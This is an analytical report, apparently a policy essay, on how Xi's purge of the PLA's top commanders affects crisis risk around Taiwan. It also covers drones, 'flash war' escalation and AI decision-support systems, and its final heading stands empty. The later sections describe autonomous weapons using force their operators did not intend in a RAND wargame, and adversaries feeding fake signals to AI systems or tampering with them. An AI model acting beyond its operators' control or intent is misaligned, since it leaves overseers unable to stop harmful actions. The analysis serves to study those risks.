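Xi has begun to rebuild the military leadership, but slowly. In December 2025 he gave the Eastern and Central theatres new commanders, both from the air force. On 3 July 2026 he promoted two more officers to full general: Wang Gang, the air force commander, and Zhang Shuguang, who took over from Zhang Shengmin as head of discipline. Earlier that year he sent senior officers on a ten-week course of political retraining. They studied his works and examined their own failings late into the night, according to a military newspaper cited in AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief,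 promotes 2 generals* (2026).

The Central Committee did not fill the empty seats on the commission when it met from 26 to 29 October. It elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo and set the next Party congress for the second half of 2027, according to China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Zhang remained the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). James Char, a scholar of the PLA in Singapore, had predicted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) that the seats would stay empty until the congress.

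### How many officers have gone

The PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, have 27 posts at the rank of full general or admiral. In September 2026 Nye and Sun could confirm the holders of only six. Lieutenant generals were filling about 20 of the others in an acting capacity.

CSIS (2026) compiled the most detailed count, a database of generals and lieutenant generals that runs to 20 February 2026. Of the 101 officers it lists, Beijing has confirmed the removal of 36, and the other 65 were missing or otherwise appeared to be in trouble. The total is therefore an estimate, and some of those 65 may return, but even 36 removals would be remarkable for a military at peace.

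M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the list with the PLA's 176 most senior posts and found that the purge had affected about 52% of them. Lin and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 officers whom Xi himself had promoted to full general or admiral since 2020 had been removed or probably had been.

These gaps will take years to fill. Normally, only officers one grade below can be promoted to lead a theatre or a service, and the purge has cut that pool by more than a third. Officers typically spend three to five years in each grade before promotion. Xi can skip these steps, as he did when he made He Weidong a vice chairman, but officers he promotes this way will have had less time to learn the job.

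### Corruption, disloyalty, faction or readiness for war

Beijing attributes the purges to both corruption and disloyalty. Thomas Christensen, a China scholar at Columbia University, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring. In his CSIS essay, he argues that the whole PLA has long been corrupt, so anyone near the top has paid, taken or ignored bribes. Corruption may therefore explain why Xi was able to remove a particular general, but not his reason for doing so.

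*Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) tested four explanations against the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon had listed as purged by December 2025. The narrowest is that Xi was targeting corruption in one sector, such as missile procurement. This fits the first year well, as 13 of the 15 officers who fell before June 2024 came from the Rocket Force or the equipment department. But 21 of the next 25 came from elsewhere.

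Another theory attributes the purges to a factional fight between Zhang's allies and a "Fujian clique" around He and Miao. Eighteen of the 43 officers had served with or near He, which is consistent with this theory. But only three of the 43, including He and Miao, came from Fujian province, and He's former commissar was not purged.

The remaining political explanation is that Xi, like Stalin, keeps his subordinates in constant fear so that none can threaten him. Wuthnow thinks this may help explain Zhang's fall. With He gone, Zhang and Liu were the only experienced operational commanders left on the commission. But few of the other purged officers had close career ties to Zhang.

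Wuthnow prefers a fourth explanation, that Xi wants the PLA ready for combat by its centenary in 2027 and is removing whoever stands in the way. Most of the officers purged after June 2024 were operational commanders, and the Party's disciplinary documents link the fight against corruption to readiness for 2027. The 2027 goal is a target for the PLA's capabilities, not a date for an attack.

The readiness theory probably explains the purge as a whole better than the other three, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any list of names is consistent with Xi removing anyone he considers unfit. The Pentagon's list also leaves out Zhang and Liu, the two cases in which politics seems most important. Career records don't show private loyalties, as Wuthnow acknowledges, and the official charges may be a pretext. Christensen suspects that the argument over Zhang sets up a false choice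 between slow progress and disloyalty, since Xi may have taken slow progress towards his military goals as a sign of disloyalty.

The motive for the purges matters because it affects what other officers learn from them. If generals were removed for taking bribes, officers would learn to avoid corruption. But Christensen considers it possible that Zhang was removed for telling Xi that the PLA could not meet the 2027 goals, in which case they would learn to keep such doubts private. Officers may not know which explanation is right, so the safest response is to avoid bribes and also keep quiet about any doubts.

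### What other governments cannot tell

In a crisis, foreign governments would want to know who was making China's decisions, who was advising Xi and whom to call.

Formally, Xi decides. In his CSIS essay, Wuthnow argues that the commission no longer works as a decision-making body. Xi may now decide alone or consult people whom outsiders cannot identify. Foreign governments could once assume that several generals with operational experience had seen an order from the commission before it was issued, but they can no longer be confident that even one has.

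American officials also have difficulty finding a Chinese counterpart to call. The defence minister, Dong Jun, meets his foreign counterparts but has no seat on the commission. An acting commander may be unsure how much he is allowed to say, and American officers may not know whether he can speak for anyone else. PLA officers left some American calls unanswered even in earlier crises, when the high command was fully staffed.

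The purge also makes Chinese military activity harder to interpret. In 2024 the PLA began each of its two large exercises around Taiwan within four days of the Taiwanese behaviour that angered Beijing. Its April 2025 exercise began 19 days after the speech by Taiwan's president that prompted it. That exercise was smaller and looked hastily organised. Its planners announced its name only on the second day, left out the usual statement of its political purpose and did not say which areas it would cover.

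Observers in Taipei or Washington could have read the delay as restraint, when it may have happened because the Eastern Theatre had just lost its commander. Lin and colleagues think the purge was the likely cause. The next exercise supports their view, since it was larger and better run and began a week after Xi appointed a new Eastern commander on 22 December. Bonny Lin allows that Beijing may have delayed both 2025 exercises for political reasons, and comparing four exercises cannot settle the question. But if a PLA delay can mean either restraint or confusion, other governments can infer less from it than they used to.

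### How fear could distort decisions inside the PLA

Christensen worries most that newly promoted officers will pass only good news up to Xi. Suppose, for illustration, that Xi thinks a force has a 50% chance of being ready for battle and asks its commander. An honest commander would report "ready" 90% of the time when the force was ready and, by mistake, 20% of the time when it was not. A "ready" report from an honest commander should raise Xi's estimate to about 82%. If fear leads commanders to report "ready" 85% of the time even when the force is not, the same report should raise his estimate only to about 51%.

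The danger depends on whether Xi knows that his officers are frightened. If he does, he will learn almost nothing from them and may be more cautious. If he believes the purge has made them more honest, he will be 82% confident that the force is ready, when the real chance is little better than even. The Party's official position is closer to the second belief. When the leadership announced the expulsion of Zhang and Liu, it declared that the military had become "purer" and more effective in combat.

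Fear may also affect what officers do. Suyash Desai, who studies the PLA's forces near India, considers two possibilities in the CSIS collection: officers may avoid initiative and fall back on scripted routines because anything new attracts attention, or they may train and enforce rules more strictly to prove their loyalty. During an encounter at sea, a cautious captain might wait for instructions while the situation worsened, and an eager one might press closer than his orders required.

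Desai's evidence does not show which effect is stronger. The purge removed six senior officers from the commands that face India, yet the number of exercises there each year barely changed. He concludes that the PLA as an institution is stronger than the people running it. Elsewhere, overall PLA activity rose in 2025 in the Taiwan Strait, in the South China Sea and near Japan. Some experts think the purge may give the PLA a reason to act more aggressively, to show that it is still strong. But the 2025 rise is weak evidence for this because it continued an older trend.

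Inexperience may be a problem even among officers who are not afraid. In February 2026, permanent appointees held only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting leaders filled another 23. They have kept daily patrols and small exercises running, but large joint operations seem to have suffered more. China held 14 exercises with Russia in 2024 but only six in 2025, and none of those six combined different services. Lin and colleagues doubt whether acting leaders have the authority or experience to handle "an unexpected accident or crisis".

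Brian Hart of CSIS thinks Xi could replace purged commanders by promoting younger officers who have worked with AI. Some analysts go further and suspect that Xi wants AI to make up for commanders he does not trust.

### Evidence from other armies

Nye and Sun compare Xi's purge with Stalin's. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin repressed more than half of the Red Army's 1,844 officers of general rank and executed at least 780. A year later the Soviet Union attacked Finland, a country of four million people, and suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties.

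The comparison is useful but far from exact. Xi has jailed or dismissed his generals rather than shooting them in large numbers, as Stalin did. The Red Army also struggled in Finland for other reasons, including the terrain and the cold, and in August 1939 the same purged army had crushed a Japanese force on the Mongolian border. Nor did the purge stop Stalin from attacking Finland. He expected a quick victory, which suggests that a weakened command does not restrain a leader who is unaware of the weakness.

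In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied the routines that follow purges. Rulers who fear a coup tend to promote for loyalty, limit realistic training, let only a few people make decisions and discourage officers from sharing information. She compared North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq, and argued that these practices explain much of why some armies fight badly. Iraq's performance improved late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of the restrictions on part of his army.

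The PLA is a mixed case by Talmadge's standard. Xi promotes for loyalty and has concentrated authority in himself, but he also demands harder and more realistic training. The damage could therefore be temporary if he lets his new commanders use their own judgement. However, Talmadge's research covers how armies fight more than how they behave in the first hours of a crisis.

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that regimes dominated by one man were more likely to start conflicts, and more likely to lose their wars, than dictatorships in which civilian elites could hold the leader to account. China's collective leadership before Xi resembled the second type. The purge has moved China towards the first by removing senior officers who might have argued with him. Weeks's findings are averages over many countries, few of which were contemplating war with a nuclear-armed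 superpower, so they are a reason for concern about the advice Xi receives but do not predict what he will do.

### Less able to invade, more likely to blunder

Most of the specialists in the CSIS collection expect the purge to make an invasion of Taiwan harder in the near term. Lin thinks any large campaign would now be extremely difficult, because it would need close coordination between services and theatres whose leaders are missing or new. Christensen adds that Xi has shown he does not trust his military, and that this distrust should help deter him. An invasion would also be a political gamble, because Xi could not present a failed one as a success.

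Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official who heads a think tank, disagrees. He told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers strengthens the cohesion and combat effectiveness of the armed forces. He may be right in the long run. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Party leaders replaced six of the seven regional commanders and cut the CMC from ten members to four, and the officers who eventually emerged modernised the PLA. Wuthnow expects something similar by the 2030s, with generals who are better educated and more confident but who may be less able to contradict Xi if he becomes too optimistic about a war.

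The near-term effect is also limited to the largest operations. A blockade of Taiwan would be much easier than an invasion. The PLA has practised blockades since 2022, and Xi could call off a real one and declare that he had taught Taipei a lesson. John Culver of the Brookings Institution argues that China has many options short of an invasion or a complete, open-ended blockade, and that these options do not need a tightly coordinated command.

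The purge can make an invasion less likely and a blunder more likely because the two depend on different decisions. Xi would have months to prepare an invasion and could postpone it if he doubted his generals. A collision between a Chinese frigate and an American destroyer could happen while seats on the CMC are still empty, and an acting commander might have minutes to report it, with little experience of the job and good reason to fear blame. If Beijing also turned to patrols and blockade drills because an invasion was too risky, Chinese and American forces would meet more often. The evidence that the purge has disrupted large operations is fairly good, but the claim that it will cause errors in a sudden crisis is a reasonable, untested inference.

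Nye and Sun take a more confrontational view. They argue that Xi needs calm to rebuild the weakened PLA, and that Washington should use this need to demand concessions that Beijing would otherwise refuse. Culver doubts that relations with the United States had much to do with the purge. Even if Nye and Sun are right about what Xi needs, military pressure would be a risky way to exploit it, because it would create more of the sudden encounters that an inexperienced command is least prepared for. Trade or diplomatic pressure would carry less of that risk.

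### The American high command as Beijing sees it

Beijing has similar, if milder, problems reading Washington. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, and Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy. General Timothy Haugh, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, lost his job that April. In August Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Kruse's agency had produced an early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, contradicting Trump's claim that they had destroyed it.

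The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for removing Kruse, but American officers could easily conclude that giving unwelcome assessments hurts their careers. If they did, a president could face the same shortage of honest advice that Christensen fears for Xi.

The American turnover is much smaller, however, and far easier to follow. The administration announces dismissals, the Senate confirms replacements in public, and the officers who leave do not disappear or face death sentences. Brown's successor, General Dan Caine, took office within two months. By contrast, American analysts may have to infer who commands China's navy from the seating at a Party meeting.

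Beijing finds it harder to judge how long an American position will last. Hegseth's tone on China softened sharply within a year, and it could harden again as quickly. Culver says the relationship could swing wildly because of events or "the pique of respective autocrats". Washington's deliberate ambiguity over Taiwan adds to the uncertainty. It restrains Beijing only if Chinese leaders treat American silence as a reason for caution. After so many changes of tone, they could instead read that silence as a sign that Trump has not decided, or that he would settle for a deal. A Chinese commander watching an American warship near the island would then have to guess whether it was on a routine patrol or the White House had sent it as a warning.

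## Encounters around Taiwan and the use of uncrewed systems

In November 2026, Chinese military aircraft flew near Taiwan on 29 of 30 days, while no allied warship sailed through the Taiwan Strait. Most encounters around the island are therefore between Chinese and Taiwanese forces. A fatal mistake in one of them could still become a crisis for the United States, which would have to decide quickly whether to help Taiwan. Some of the aircraft and boats involved are now uncrewed, which affects what commanders are willing to risk and what the other side can infer from a sudden move.

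### Flights and ships near the island

Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 Chinese sorties, or flights by individual aircraft, in November. This was the highest monthly total of 2026, according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a summary from George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor. Of these, 202 entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a large area beyond its airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. The Chinese navy kept an average of nearly eight ships a day near the island, also the highest monthly average that year.

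The PLA still flew much less in 2026 than in 2025. Connell's monthly figures add up to 2,558 sorties from January to November 2026, whereas Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, put the 2025 total at more than 5,400. Experts told Zhang that better relations with Washington and unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei might explain the drop. Beijing has meanwhile relied more on civilian ships. Taiwan's coast guard reported a record 244 sightings of Chinese government vessels in July, according to Lendon (2026), in *Chinese government ships spotted in record numbers off Taiwan in July*.

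The flights come in bursts. Several times a month, the PLA holds what it calls a joint combat readiness patrol by warplanes and warships. Four such patrols accounted for 37% of November's sorties, but none took place on 2 November, the busiest day of the year, when Taiwan counted 49 aircraft.

For decades China and Taiwan mostly kept to their own halves of the strait, separated by an unofficial median line that an American general drew in the 1950s. Chinese aircraft began crossing it routinely in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. In November 2026 they crossed it 137 times.

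Taiwan used to get some time and a fairly clear warning when Chinese aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs a little over four minutes to get from the line to the coast. When crossings were rare, a crossing was abnormal, and Taiwanese commanders could respond before the aircraft came any closer. Now that crossings are common, commanders can infer very little from one. They have to wait for some other sign, and the aircraft may be only a minute or two from the coast by the time they see it.

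### Large exercises, announced and unannounced

After Pelosi's visit, the PLA held several days of live-fire drills around Taiwan and fired ballistic missiles, some of them over the island. It has held five more large exercises since. *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* (Tang, 2026) compiles the Taiwanese defence ministry's figures for these exercises. The vessel column adds up daily counts, so a ship that stayed for three days counts three times.

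| Exercise | Date | Days | Aircraft sorties | Naval vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sword | April 2023 | 3 | 232 | 32 |
| Joint Sword-2024A | May 2024 | 2 | 111 | 46 |
| Joint Sword-2024B | October 2024 | 1 | 153 | 14 |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | April 2025 | 2 | 135 | 38 |
| Justice Mission 2025 | December 2025 | 3 | 210 | 48 |

Justice Mission was not much larger than its predecessors by these numbers, but it came closer to Taiwan. Beijing announced it at about 7:30 a.m. on 29 December, two weeks after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms package for the island. *Creeping Closer*, by Reed, Connell and Walberg, reports that five of the eight exercise zones reached into Taiwan's territorial waters, although Chinese ships stayed outside them. The PLA declared the eighth zone only by radio. On the second day its army fired 27 rockets into the sea north and south of Taiwan. Taiwanese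 media reported that ten of them landed within 24 nautical miles of the coast, closer than in any earlier drill.

Tang thinks the PLA also held back so that neither Washington nor Taipei would mistake the exercise for an invasion. The PLA kept its exercise zones well away from Japan's nearest islands, even though a real blockade would probably have to close the gap between those islands and Taiwan. One rocket brigade fired north, where its rockets were less likely to look like an attack on Taiwan's Penghu Islands. Tang infers these motives from the drills, but if he is right, the PLA is also aware of the danger of misreading.

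China held no large exercise around Taiwan in the first half of 2026. In October, Taiwan's defence ministry was watching for one as the usual season approached, according to *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). In early November, China sent a large fleet to sea without announcing it. A senior Taiwanese security official told Lee and Blanchard (*China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026) that China had gathered more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels and practised attacks on other armed forces and on cities. The official compared the deployment to a robber showing a bank teller the muzzle of a gun hidden in a coat, and said it was larger than the naval deployment for Justice Mission.

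China's defence ministry, by contrast, called the carrier group's part in the deployment routine annual training. A Global Times editorial, *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026), added that the PLA had no duty to tell anyone about its exercises and was moving from occasional large drills to a constant presence. Yang's CSIS analysis, *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (2026), concluded that the deployment was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. This explanation fits the mixture of units at sea at least as well as the Taiwanese official's. But Yang published it on 23 November, about two weeks after the fleet was at its largest, and Taiwan would have had to recognise preparations for an attack much sooner.

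### When an exercise looks like an attack

Armed forces have good reason to make their exercises realistic, but realistic exercises make real preparations for an attack harder to recognise. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, has said that the growing number of drills makes it harder to tell when Beijing might be moving from training to war, Taiwan News reported.

A warning sign loses much of its value when it becomes common. Suppose a fleet of 100 ships is as good a sign of attack as the alarm that raised the trusting government's estimate from 1% to about 15%. If the PLA starts gathering such fleets in 45% of ordinary weeks instead of 5%, seeing one should raise the estimate from 1% to only about 2%. The defender then has to rely on later signs, such as troops boarding landing craft, which leave less time to act.

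The defender can become so used to drills that it misses preparations for a real attack. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked across the canal in October 1973, and many Israeli officers mistook the final preparations for another exercise. In February 2022, Russian troops who had been on manoeuvres in Belarus invaded Ukraine from there. A defender that remembers such cases can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary drill as an attack.

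Taiwan is more worried about missing a real attack. Koo argues that once key warning signs appear, Taiwan must assume the worst and take countermeasures immediately, according to the Taipei Times (2025). When China drills around the strait, announced or not, Taiwanese units take up fighting positions with live ammunition, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025). The ministry told lawmakers in a report covered by the Taipei Times that if China suddenly attacks, every unit is to begin its combat mission without waiting for orders.

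The case for that rule is strong, because China's first missiles would probably hit headquarters and communications, and a unit that waited for orders might never receive any. But the rule leaves a local commander to judge whether an attack has begun, perhaps with only a radar screen and no working telephone line. The ministry did not explain how units would confirm an attack.

Taiwan's precautions can also alarm Beijing. In June 2026 Taiwan's armed forces spent five days practising a rapid move to a war footing, and Koo explained that the warning time for an attack was shortening. A Chinese spokesperson said the drills showed a "malicious intent to seek independence by force", according to Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (2026). That statement may well have been propaganda, but PLA officers who see Taiwanese missile crews leave their bases with live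 ammunition still have to consider what the crews will do next.

The Global Times editorial claims that a steady PLA presence reduces miscalculation because it is visible and predictable. Frequent contact could help, since pilots and radar crews learn how the other side normally behaves. But a fleet that arrives without notice is hardly predictable. *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (Blanchard, 2026) reports that Taiwan's annual threat review in August described Beijing as increasingly unpredictable. Better sensors would also help Taiwan, and its defence ministry is developing long-endurance drones with radar and infrared cameras to watch for attack preparations. Justice Mission was not a complete surprise, because Taiwanese intelligence had noticed unusual activity several days earlier.

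### Chinese, American and Taiwanese drones

Drones took part in all four of November's joint patrols. They also fly on quiet days, such as 22 November, when three of the six aircraft that Taiwan detected were drones, according to ETTV America's *5架次共機越中線！6共機、12共艦再擾台* (2026). Chung (2026) reported in *What a helicopter’s flight in the Taiwan Strait says* that in July the PLA may have been practising strikes in which drones and helicopters find targets for rocket artillery. China has also converted old J-6 fighters into jet-powered attack drones, which would look much like crewed fighters on radar and could force Taiwan to use up missiles at the start of a war.

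American plans are more ambitious. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing China as the reason. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. The Trump administration handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and asked Congress for more than $50 billion to fund the group's drones and related systems in 2027.

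The idea behind much of this spending is known as "Hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Pacific, described it in 2024. If a Chinese invasion fleet set out, thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would attack it in the strait and delay it for about a month while larger American forces arrived. The plan could deter an invasion by making success less likely, but it depends on launching the drones early, from places within reach of Chinese missiles. In a crisis, this would give the PLA a reason to destroy the drones before launch and American commanders a reason to launch them before they could be destroyed.

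American drones already operate near Chinese forces in peacetime. *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines* (Zhang, 2026) cites a think tank's finding that US reconnaissance over the South China Sea is moving towards drones and Philippine bases.

Taiwan has fewer drones but is spending heavily to catch up. In August 2026 its legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion ($7.3 billion) to buy and develop uncrewed systems, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026). Small drones suit Taiwan because its forces expect to fight from scattered positions, possibly cut off from headquarters.

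### Cheaper risks

A government that would not send a crew close to a hostile coast may be willing to send a drone. Its rival may also be more willing to jam, seize or shoot down a drone than a crewed craft.

China and the United States have already had an incident involving an uncrewed system. On 15 December 2016 the *Bowditch*, a US Navy survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders measured the water's temperature and saltiness, which affect how sonar works. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the *Bowditch* lowered a small boat and took one of the gliders. The Americans demanded it back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed away.

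The Pentagon said that the glider, worth about $150,000, had the same legal immunity as a US government vessel. Beijing replied that its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to protect passing ships. Five days later, the Chinese navy returned the glider near where it had taken it.

The absence of a crew probably made the seizure more likely and the dispute easier to settle. Chinese sailors would have taken a far greater risk by seizing a boat with Americans aboard, and Washington could wait for an answer because nobody was a prisoner. In 2001, by contrast, a collision killed a Chinese pilot and left 24 Americans in Chinese custody. Foreign governments never learned for certain whether Beijing had ordered the seizure or the Chinese captain had acted on his own.

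Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tested whether people react more calmly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In the experiments behind *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he gave teams of national security professionals a crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. He randomly assigned each team to lose either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a crewed aircraft generally chose more forceful responses, and his surveys showed a similar pattern. Because the scenarios were otherwise identical, the crew is the most likely reason for the difference.

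A real crisis went much the same way in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then cancelled them. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg's results concern what happens after an incident, but drones may also make incidents more common. Suppose, for illustration, that ten dangerous encounters between crewed aircraft each have a 1% chance of leading to a wider clash. The chance of at least one wider clash is then about 10%. If drones cut the risk per encounter to 0.2% but commanders accept 100 encounters instead of ten, the chance rises to about 18%. With 20 encounters, it falls to about 4%. Whether drones make the strait safer therefore depends partly on how many more dangerous encounters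 the two sides accept when they use drones. Experiments on a single shootdown cannot measure this.

Both sides also need to know whether an aircraft is crewed. A Taiwanese missile crew might kill a Chinese pilot if it mistook an approaching fighter for a J-6 converted into a drone.

### Orders, faults and lost links

When a crewed ship makes a dangerous turn, another captain can radio its bridge and ask what it is doing. A drone boat may have no one who can answer, because its operator may be hundreds of miles away or its software may have made the turn without a human command.

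New uncrewed systems sometimes act in ways that nobody ordered. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another crashed into its side and rode up over the deck. If the second boat had hit a Chinese frigate, the PLA would have had to decide whether to believe an American explanation that the software had failed.

That explanation would be hard to believe, because a government that wanted to test a rival's defences could deliberately send a drone across a line and blame a fault if anyone objected. By Fearon's reasoning, the rival will therefore tend to discount the excuse even when it is true. Secrecy about how the software works makes the problem worse, since the best proof of a fault might be data that neither armed force wants to share.

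The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a drone was there. During Justice Mission the PLA released video that it said one of its drones had filmed near Taipei, but Taiwan's defence ministry said no drone had entered its airspace. *共軍30機「環台」侵擾 2無人機「穿梭」台日間水道* (吳, 2026) reported that Japan sent fighters on 12 November 2026 to meet a drone that flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni. Tokyo described the drone only as "presumed" Chinese.

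A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link. If it loses the link, its software usually makes it circle, land or fly home, but these routines can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back, and it flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington, before the operators regained control.

In a crisis around Taiwan, each side would have reason to jam the other's communication links. A Chinese ship might jam a nearby American drone simply to stop it watching, and the drone might then follow a pre-set route towards Chinese forces. Any resulting escalation would be inadvertent, even though the ship jammed the drone deliberately.

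Heavy jamming also encourages armed forces to build drones that can keep operating without a communications link. For a weapon, this may mean letting the software choose targets. Drone boats that stop whenever they lose contact would be of little use to Hellscape, because the PLA could stop the whole fleet with jammers.

### The "flash war" argument

Once uncrewed systems on both sides can act without a link to their operators, they can also react to each other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, has warned that they might do so too fast for people to intervene. In *Army of None* (2018), he called the result a "flash war".

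The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, it began in a volatile market when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes.

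Trading programs have caused a market crash that no trader wanted, because rules that each looked sensible by themselves combined badly. Armed drone boats could escalate a conflict in a similar way. If two groups of boats each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received, the violence grows by 44% after each has responded once, and reaches about six times its original level after five such rounds. If each answers with 20% less force, the violence shrinks to about a tenth of its original level over the same five rounds. Neither government can predict which will happen, because each keeps its rules secret.

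The crash ended when the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A flash war would be worse in both respects because, as Scharre points out, war has no referee who can call a pause, and nobody can cancel the sinking of a ship.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but weapons have to travel. A drone boat doing 40 knots needs 15 minutes to cover ten nautical miles, which may be long enough for an officer to call it back if the link still works. Missiles leave far less time. Drones also run out of ammunition and can attack only what is within range, whereas the trading programs could pass the same contracts around repeatedly. Armed forces can also require a person's approval before their machines fire.

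The first exchange might also destroy only machines. Leaders would then have to decide whether to go further, and Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest many would hesitate. A flash war is more dangerous if the machines are defending or next to crewed ships, because people could die before any leader knew fighting had begun. Humans probably still pilot most of the drones around Taiwan today, so this danger comes more from the forces now on order than from those on patrol.

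### Why one wargame was less reassuring

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND Corporation study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which experts played out a confrontation between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. Both sides had many AI-enabled systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them. At one point, systems set to act autonomously used force in a situation that the players had not foreseen and in which they did not want to fight. The speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation.

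RAND's finding is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's because the two projects studied different things. In his games an aircraft might have nobody aboard, but people always decided how to respond to its loss. In RAND's game machines made some of those decisions. People may care less about losing a drone, but that does not help if software has already fired back. Lin-Greenberg's evidence is stronger for the narrow question he asked, since he compared randomly assigned teams. RAND ran a single exploratory game without a comparison group, which can show how such an escalation could happen but not how often it would.

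The RAND players also gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. Outside a game, that signal could easily go unnoticed. A Chinese captain can see an American drone boat approaching, but not whether a person is steering it or whether its software is allowed to fire. Some experts have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, partly to make it visible how much autonomy a system has. Until the two sides have one, the captain may have to assume that the boat can fire on its own.

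## AI tools in the hands of commanders and operators

Software increasingly helps captains judge whether an approaching drone is dangerous. American and Chinese forces are both buying such decision-support systems, largely because each hopes to decide faster than the other. A person usually still makes the final decision, but may see the software's conclusions without the evidence behind them, and may have less than a minute to question them.

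### One contact, from radar to decision

Suppose that during a crisis an American destroyer east of Taiwan detects an aircraft flying towards it from 60 nautical miles away. The aircraft is a new type of Chinese drone sent to take photographs, but nobody on the ship knows that. Many decision-support systems would handle the contact in roughly the following order.

The system starts with data from sensors such as the ship's radar, which measures the aircraft's position, height and speed. An enemy can interfere at this stage, for example with a small decoy that reflects as much radar energy as a bomber. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, found that PLA authors expect adversaries to deceive the PLA's AI systems with fake signals, maps and videos.

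The software then combines the radar track with other data, such as radio signals and satellite images, in a step called fusion. It must determine which data come from the same object. If a Chinese fighter is transmitting near the drone, the software may attach the fighter's signal to the drone's track, and every later step will treat the two as one aircraft.

The software then classifies the contact by comparing it with its training examples. Many classifiers divide a total of 100% among the types they were trained to recognize. One trained only on fighters, patrol planes and airliners has to fit an unfamiliar drone into those three types, and might report "fighter, 95%". That figure means the contact resembles a fighter much more than a patrol plane or an airliner. An officer could easily read it as a 95% chance that the aircraft is a fighter, but it doesn't account for the possibility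 that the contact is none of the three.

Assessing intent is harder still. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University have worked on predicting whether a drone is there to watch, attack or act as a decoy. Software can learn from flight records what aircraft did, but the records seldom show why. The software may also lack context that would change a human's reading, such as a phone call an hour earlier in which Beijing told Washington to expect a reconnaissance flight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving humans to judge an adversary's intent.

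The system now proposes options, such as calling the aircraft by radio, sending a fighter to look at it, switching on the missile-guidance radar or firing. It ranks them by whatever its designers chose to measure. If they measured the ship's safety but not how Chinese forces would react, the system could rank switching on the guidance radar first, although the PLA might take it as the start of an attack.

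Finally, an officer approves or rejects the recommendation. Suppose each of the first four steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the screen shows only the fourth step's 95%, the officer will expect one mistake in 20 when the true rate is nearly one in five. Real errors are not independent, since a later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it.

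If the officer switches on the guidance radar because of a wrong classification and the PLA responds with force, the escalation is inadvertent. CSET's analysts also describe how escalation could be deliberate. Commanders who discover that an enemy has tampered with an AI system may no longer know which of their forces they can rely on, and if war already seems close, they may decide to attack while they still can.

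### What American forces use

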